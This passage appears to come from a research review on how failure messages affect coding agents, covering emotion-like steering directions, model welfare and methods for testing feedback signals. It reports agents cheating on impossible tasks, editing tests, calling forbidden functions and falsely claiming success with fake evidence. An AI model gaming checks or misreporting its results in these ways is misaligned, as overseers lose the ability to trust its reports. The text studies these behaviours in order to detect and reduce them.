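Qwen's 0% cheating rate at −0.5 in the table is largely due to the model no longer recognising its failures. In 13 of 20 runs at this setting, it claimed that the test had passed, even directly after a message that it had failed. Among runs without cheating, it pointed out the contradiction in 99% of its replies to rejections at −0.25, but in only 10% at −0.5.

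This problem did not appear on a solvable version of the same task. The model solved that version in all 20 runs at −0.5, because its belief that the tests had passed was correct there. Any attempt to make a model calmer therefore needs to be tested on a task where success depends on noticing a failure.

#### Limits of the signal

In Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which cheating occurred in other runs, so the rise within a run was more informative than the level. When a run with cheating was paired at random with one without, the run with cheating had the larger rise 77% of the time. A monitor with that accuracy could select runs for review, but it would raise too many false alarms to be used to stop runs automatically.

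The results also differed between models. In GPT-OSS, failed runs had high task badness whether or not the model cheated. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on a task where the model could get the answer by calling a forbidden function, but adding the direction didn't increase it. In Gemma, steering changed cheating on ImpossibleBench in both directions but had no effect on a second task, where the model could copy a competitor's work. The instructions for that task were ambiguous, and the model may not have treated copying as forbidden.

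The steering strengths that had an effect in Qwen were about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before cheating, so task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that happens without steering.

### Imitation, task progress or welfare

#### Imitating human text

The simplest explanation is that models learned these patterns from human writing, in which people who fail repeatedly become upset and sometimes cut corners. The three base models' similar behaviour supports this, as does Anthropic's finding that the emotion directions already exist after pretraining. Anthropic compares the assistant to a character that the model plays using what it has learned about people.

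Imitating people can involve more than copying their words. To predict what a desperate person will do next, a model needs an internal representation of desperation that affects actions as well as words. The steering results fit this explanation, including the cases where the model cheated while sounding calm. They are evidence against the narrower claim that the model only adds emotional phrases to decisions it would have made anyway.

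#### Tracking progress

The internal signal could also be an estimate of how the task is going, which any capable agent needs. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. Steering along this direction changes the model's confidence, and activations along it affect how often the model goes back to try another approach. Task badness is similar in some respects, since it rises with failures and, in Qwen, falls when the tests pass.

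But progress can't be the whole explanation. *Breaking Bad* splits the task badness direction into a part that overlaps with 53 emotion directions and a remainder about the task. At the same dose, subtracting the emotional part cut cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. The paper also builds its own version of the value axis and finds almost no overlap with task badness, though differences in how the directions were constructed could explain that.

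#### Whether welfare is at stake

If distress-like text reflects a state that is bad for the model, repeated rejection could harm the model as well as its work. Shah argues for training models to express less distress despite the uncertainty, because the training takes little effort and would be worthwhile if the question turned out to matter. This argument is weaker if the training only hides the state. Anthropic warns that models trained to suppress emotional expression may learn to conceal internal states that still influence them.

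Soligo and colleagues looked for this problem in Gemma. Training only the last 20 layers did little, while training a few middle layers worked almost as well as training all of them. Internal signs of negative emotion also fell. These results suggest that the training changed more than the final choice of words. But the researchers measured those signs through emotion words in Gemma's vocabulary, so they could have missed a state that isn't linked to such words in the model.

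Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's directions represent concepts of emotions and are not emotions themselves. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for some time, and they find no comparable set of changes in the model. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, so evidence of such changes could persuade them that the model has emotions. Strong steering made Qwen fail to recognise failed tests, which might look like such a change, but the steering was artificially strong and also reduced the model's abilities.

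Anthropic's own results are another reason for caution, because the emotion directions mostly reflect whatever matters for the current text and don't continuously track the assistant's mood. When the model writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels anything.

None of these experiments can settle the welfare question. Steering shows that an internal pattern affects behaviour, which would be true whether or not the model feels anything. A model's statements about what it feels are also weak evidence, because it learned from human text how people describe their feelings.

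### Choosing the tone and number of failure messages

These studies used blunt rejections, impossible tasks and artificial steering, so applying their findings to ordinary coding agents is an inference. The evidence on visible distress comes mainly from Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5, and newer models may respond differently.

The number of rejections seems to matter more than how polite they are, so a harness could limit how many failures it reports in a row before starting a new attempt or asking a person for help. With ordinary user requests, no model in Soligo and colleagues' tests scored 5 or more before the third turn, so three failures is a reasonable first limit to try. None of the studies tested such a limit.

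A plain, factual tone is the safest choice. Insults brought no benefit, and in Ozer and Nti's exploratory result, a statement about repeated failure and criticism increased cheating. Both findings are reasons to leave out blame. Praise such as "You're getting closer!" can misinform the model about its progress. Telling the model that it may conclude a task is impossible is more useful. The reassuring prompts for Gemma included this permission, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the kind words.

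The harness can also remove apologies and self-criticism from the transcript while keeping the facts about each attempt. It should probably do this after every turn, because a single cleanup had only a temporary effect in the tests with Gemma.

In the `median` repair, a message such as "Wrong again. This is your fourth failure" contains no information about the bug. The stated number of failures may also raise task badness, so the harness can keep the count to itself and send this instead:

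"For [1, 3], the function returned 3, but the description requires 2. Revise the function, or reply 'blocked' and explain why."

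## Testing a penalty signal before relying on it

A penalty signal such as a failure message can stop an agent from repeating a mistake but also reduce the number of jobs it finishes. To check for this, a developer has to run the agent on the same jobs with and without the signal. Before the test, the developer states which behaviour should change, chooses which side effects to measure, and writes a decision rule. The developer then runs several versions of the signal, compares them, and applies the rule.

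Suppose the harness in the `median` repair runs the tests after each edit. The developer wants to know whether to send the agent this message when the tests fail: "The edit failed. For [1, 3], the new line read past the end of the list."

### State the behaviour to be changed

A program can check whether an agent submits an edit that has already failed in the same job, whereas "the agent should learn from its failures" is too vague to count. But an agent can stop repeating one wrong edit and write a different one that is also wrong, as small models did when Gumaan blocked the failed text. The main measure should therefore be the share of jobs the agent solves, judged by tests it can't see, with repeated edits as a second measure.

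One function can't give a reliable rate, so the developer needs a few hundred similar repair jobs. Some should be jobs the agent already solves without the message, because only these can show whether the message disrupts good work. Others should contain a faulty test, to show whether the agent cheats or abandons a correct function.

### Choose the side effects to measure

For a coding agent, the list should include changes to the tests, "blocked" replies on solvable tasks, and false reports of success. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of failed runs. The developer should therefore compare the agent's final report with the test log.

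Inserted text can also do harm just by being there. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on a bookkeeping task with 400 easy steps. At each step the model received a record, wrote how many it had received so far, added two numbers, and marked the record if its code had appeared before.

Without inserted text, the model never miscounted in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, it miscounted in all 20 runs, and the same happened on a second computer. Errors tended to persist because the model based each count on its previous one. When Serval raised a single count in the history by 10, the model carried the error forward in every run.

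Helpful text caused the same problem. Giving the model a list of the codes that had already appeared cut its errors in recognising duplicates by about three quarters, but it again miscounted in all 20 runs. Repeating the rules before each record led to miscounting in six of eight runs. A developer who measured only errors on duplicates would have kept the list and missed the miscounting.

Scoring each side effect separately is also important. Serval's original scoring program gave each answer only one label, so an answer with both a counting error and an arithmetic error was labelled only as a counting error. With the irrelevant text, this hid half of the arithmetic errors on one of the computers and made arithmetic look better than it was. Separate scoring showed no clear change in arithmetic.

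The experiment used one model, which answered without reasoning first, and a very simple counter. A coding agent may be less fragile, but it also has to track things over many steps, such as which tests still fail.

### Run the comparison arms

An arm is a set of runs that all receive the same version of the signal. The jobs, model, sampling settings and step limit should be the same in every arm. For the `median` message, the arms could be:

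| Arm | What the agent receives after a failed edit | What a comparison with the full message isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | An empty tool result | The total effect of the message |
| Neutral message | "Edit recorded." | The effect of reporting a failure, beyond that of receiving any message |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | A sentence about the project's folder names | The effect of the content, beyond that of a longer context |
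| Random signal | A failure message from an unrelated job | Whether the details have to match this failure |
| Reversed signal | "The edit passed all tests." | Whether the agent uses the verdict |
| Plain retries | The original file and context, with the same number of attempts | Whether the message is better than simply trying again |

For an announced penalty, the developer can put the same kinds of text in the instructions and also compare "10 points" with "100 points".

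The control texts need care. Gumaan notes that "Call recorded.", which was meant to be neutral, might sound slightly positive. Gumaan's random failure was another altered version of the call under test, so a model could still copy most of the text. A failure from an unrelated job avoids this. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) kept the template and the number of rounds the same in its random arm but shuffled which faults belonged to which inputs.

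#### Why plain retries are essential

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used arms like these with three open models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. He tested 290 pairs, each made up of a model and a Python problem it had already failed eight times. Each arm allowed four new attempts per pair, and a pair counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

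| What the model received | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| The original problem only (plain retries) | 26 |
| The failed program and facts from its failed tests | 26 |
| Facts from failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| The failed program and general advice | 11 |
| The failed program alone | 8 |

Adding test facts to the failed program raised the number of solved pairs from 8 to 26. General advice with the same number of bullet points raised it only to 11, so the facts themselves seem to have helped. But plain retries also solved 26, so the facts may only have made up for the harm of showing the failed program.

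These models were very small, the problems were hard for them, and the advantage of facts over general advice reversed in a separate sample of 60 pairs. But a test on a larger model gives similar reason for caution. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3.5-27B to reflect at regular intervals while it worked on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. Compared with ordinary runs, reflection gained 6.6% of the tasks and lost 4.8%. Splitting a similar budget between two fresh starts gained 6.0% and lost 3.6%, a slightly larger net gain.

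#### When the content matters

Xu and colleagues also trained the model to criticise its own work. They then stopped runs at points where the agent had gone wrong, changed only the criticism it read, and let it continue for eight turns. They counted a run as recovered if the agent repaired more tests than it broke.

| Criticism in the context | Runs that recovered | Rate of newly failing tests |
|---|---|---|
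| The agent's own criticism | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| General text of the same length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Fluent advice in the wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |

General text made little difference, so neither the extra length nor the pause explains the benefit. Wrong advice was clearly worse than none, which shows that the trained agent acted on the content of the criticism and that a mistaken diagnosis could do harm.

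The content of feedback can matter much less than it seems. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that made a Qwen3-14B agent look at its surroundings again after it had received outdated information. On 67 ALFWorld tasks, the extra look rescued ten runs that would have failed. Eight of those ten still succeeded when the harness performed the same action but hid the result from the agent. Without this comparison, readers could easily have credited the updated information for all ten.

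Serval's experiment gave the opposite result for a reminder. The model miscounted in 15 of 20 shorter runs when irrelevant text came before every record. Adding the correct count before each record prevented every error, while neutral text of the same length left errors in 19 runs, so the benefit didn't come from length. However, the reminder relied on a program that always had the correct count.

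### An accurate warning that lowers success

It seems reasonable to warn an agent only when it is likely to fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a small model trained on steps from earlier runs to predict failure. On tasks it hadn't seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rates the failing one as more likely to fail 94% of the time.

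If the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The researchers tried both interventions with the critic's original probabilities and with adjusted ones, which gave four versions. The harness could intervene up to three times per run.

Three agents were tested on 100 HotPotQA questions, 202 ALFWorld tasks and 30 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The ranges cover the four versions.

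| Agent and benchmark | Success without intervention | Success with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57% | 50–55% |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70% | 67–70% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3-8B, GAIA | 19% | 9–14% |
| GLM-4.7, GAIA | 34% | 23–31% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 47% | 12–17% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 6% | 7–9% |
| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 15% | 13–16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16% | 15–17% |

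No version improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA. The clearest gain was 2.8 percentage points on ALFWorld for Qwen, which almost always failed there without help.

According to Vasudev and colleagues, all the losses came from runs in which the agent would have given the right answer within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately named the actress from the series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The harness intervened, the agent started searching, and the harness kept intervening until the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

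The high AUROC didn't prevent this, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks examples, not how often it raises false alarms at a given cutoff. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, the harness intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen had failed only 42 without help. Qwen could therefore answer at least 36 of the 78 by itself.

As a control, Vasudev and colleagues intervened at random moments, about as often as the critic did. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 49% with random interventions, 51% with the critic and 57% without intervention, so most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. More detailed warnings, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen's success rate from 50% to 54% but lowered MiniMax's from 37% to 25%.

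Delaying the signal until after the fifth step reduced the harm on HotPotQA but removed Qwen's gain on ALFWorld. A delay is therefore worth testing, though it isn't a safe default.

Even a real error doesn't always call for a warning. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

### Weighing rescues against disruptions

A signal rescues a run if it turns a failure into a success, and disrupts a run if it turns a success into a failure. The earlier formula for unguided self-correction applies here too. If b is the success rate without the signal, r the share of failing runs that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts, then

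net change = (1 − b)r − bd

Suppose the `median` agent solves 80% of its repair jobs without the failure message. The message rescues 20% of the failing jobs and disrupts 6% of the successful ones. Then

0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.04 − 0.048 = −0.008

The message lowers the agent's success rate by 0.8 percentage points, from 80% to 79.2%. In 1,000 jobs, it fixes 40 of the 200 that would have failed but breaks 48 of the 800 that would have succeeded. It is more than three times as likely to fix a failing job as to break a successful one, but there are four times as many successful jobs.

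The signal helps only if

b < r / (r + d)

With these rates, the limit is 77%. If a weaker agent solved 60% of the jobs and had the same r and d, the message would add 4.4 points. A developer should therefore repeat the test after switching to a better model, because a signal that helped the old model may hurt the new one's results.

The same calculation applies to real results on 100 HotPotQA questions. Qwen answered 58 correctly without intervention. The harness corrected 7 of the 42 failures but turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures, for a net loss of four questions.

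#### What a small pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. Their ALFWorld pilot gave b = 11%, r = 12% and d = 56%, which correctly predicted a gain. But the disruption rate, d, probably came from only about 16 successful runs, so the true rate could easily be between 30% and 80%. A pilot of this size can detect a large loss like MiniMax's, but not a loss of one or two points.

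Their published totals are also a poor basis for planning another test. The totals for GLM on HotPotQA and GAIA combined are 58 rescues and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear gain, but none of the four versions improved GLM's success rate on either benchmark.

Random sampling can also make a signal seem to change results when it has no effect. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving every job, a second run without any signal will, on average, "rescue" 80% of the failures and "disrupt" 20% of the successes, for a net change of zero. Running the no-signal arm twice shows how many changes happen by chance. Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this noise by using greedy decoding and splitting each run at the same point, then continuing with and without the extra look.

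### Decide

The decision rule should include the smallest improvement worth having and the largest side effect the developer will accept. For the `median` message, the developer could require that the share of jobs solved be at least 3 percentage points higher than with plain retries, and that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise in cheating be no more than 5 points.

#### How many runs are needed

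Feedback on repeated submissions raised cheating from 33% to 38% in the impossible tasks described earlier. To detect a change of this size, a test with two independent arms needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs in each arm. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two cheating rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. This gives

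7.85 × (0.2211 + 0.2356) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,430

runs in each arm. With only 100 runs per arm, the test could reliably detect a rise from 33% to about 52%, but would usually miss a smaller one. Running one job 1,430 times isn't enough either, because it shows only how the agent behaves on that job.

Using the same jobs in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed, because only jobs whose outcomes differ between the arms affect the comparison. If the signal causes cheating on 10% of the jobs and prevents it on another 5%, about 470 pairs of runs are enough. But detecting the 0.8-point loss in the earlier example would take about 10,800 pairs. Few developers can run that many, so it makes more sense to decide in advance which losses are large enough to matter.

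#### Reading the result

A signal can be harmful even if a test finds no statistically significant effect. In Serval's test, irrelevant text had no significant effect on arithmetic, but on one computer the 95% interval ran from 41% fewer errors to about 60% more. The developer should check whether the worst value in the interval would be acceptable.

Measuring more side effects makes false alarms more likely. With five independent measures and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm even if the signal does nothing. İşcan used a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Trying many wordings and keeping the best also favours wordings that did well by chance, so the final comparison should use new jobs.

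If the signal helps some runs and disrupts others, the harness can try to use it selectively. Xiao and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success with and without the extra look, and to trigger the look only when the likely benefit outweighed the risk. In 300 new runs, this rescued 11 and disrupted 2, raising the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simpler rule, which triggered the look after suspicious observations and did so about as often, gained 2 percentage points. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

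### From a symptom to the next check

Overall rates show whether a signal works, but transcripts are more useful for finding out why it doesn't. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system that corrects coding agents while they work, reports that some agents ignored the correction and others ended the task early. The table illustrates these and other symptoms with the `median` repair. The causes it lists are possibilities to test, since different problems can produce the same symptom.

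| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the same faulty line again | It copies the line from the transcript, or the line was already its preferred answer | Replace the line with a description and compare repeats; if log-probabilities are available, measure the corrective gain |
| It behaves the same with "10 points" and "100 points" | The size of the penalty has little influence | Set the threshold in code and compare the results |
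| Neutral text helps as much as the failure message | The extra turn or attempt causes the gain | Compare both with the same number of plain retries |
| It replaces a correct function after a failure message | The test is wrong, or the message interrupts good work | Compare the test with the description, and run hidden tests on every version of the function |
| It passes the test for [1, 3] but returns 3.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] | It has fitted the function to the visible test | Add hidden tests with longer lists |
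| It edits the test file | Passing the tests seems to take priority over the description | Make the file read-only, state which has priority, and measure cheating again |
| It replies "blocked" on a job it could solve | The option to stop is too easy to use | Run solvable jobs with and without the option, and require a specific reason |
| It reports success although a test failed | It overlooked the result or invented evidence | Compare its report with the test log, and let the harness decide when the job is finished |
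| It ignores the message | The message is too vague, or the agent had already settled on another plan | Name the failing input, and test the message at an earlier or later step |
| It loses track of which tests still fail | Repeated messages interfere with information it has to carry forward | Remove old messages, and compare a current list of failing tests with neutral text of the same length |
| It repairs `median` but then makes a mistake in the percentile function | A stored lesson is too general | Run the percentile job with and without the note |
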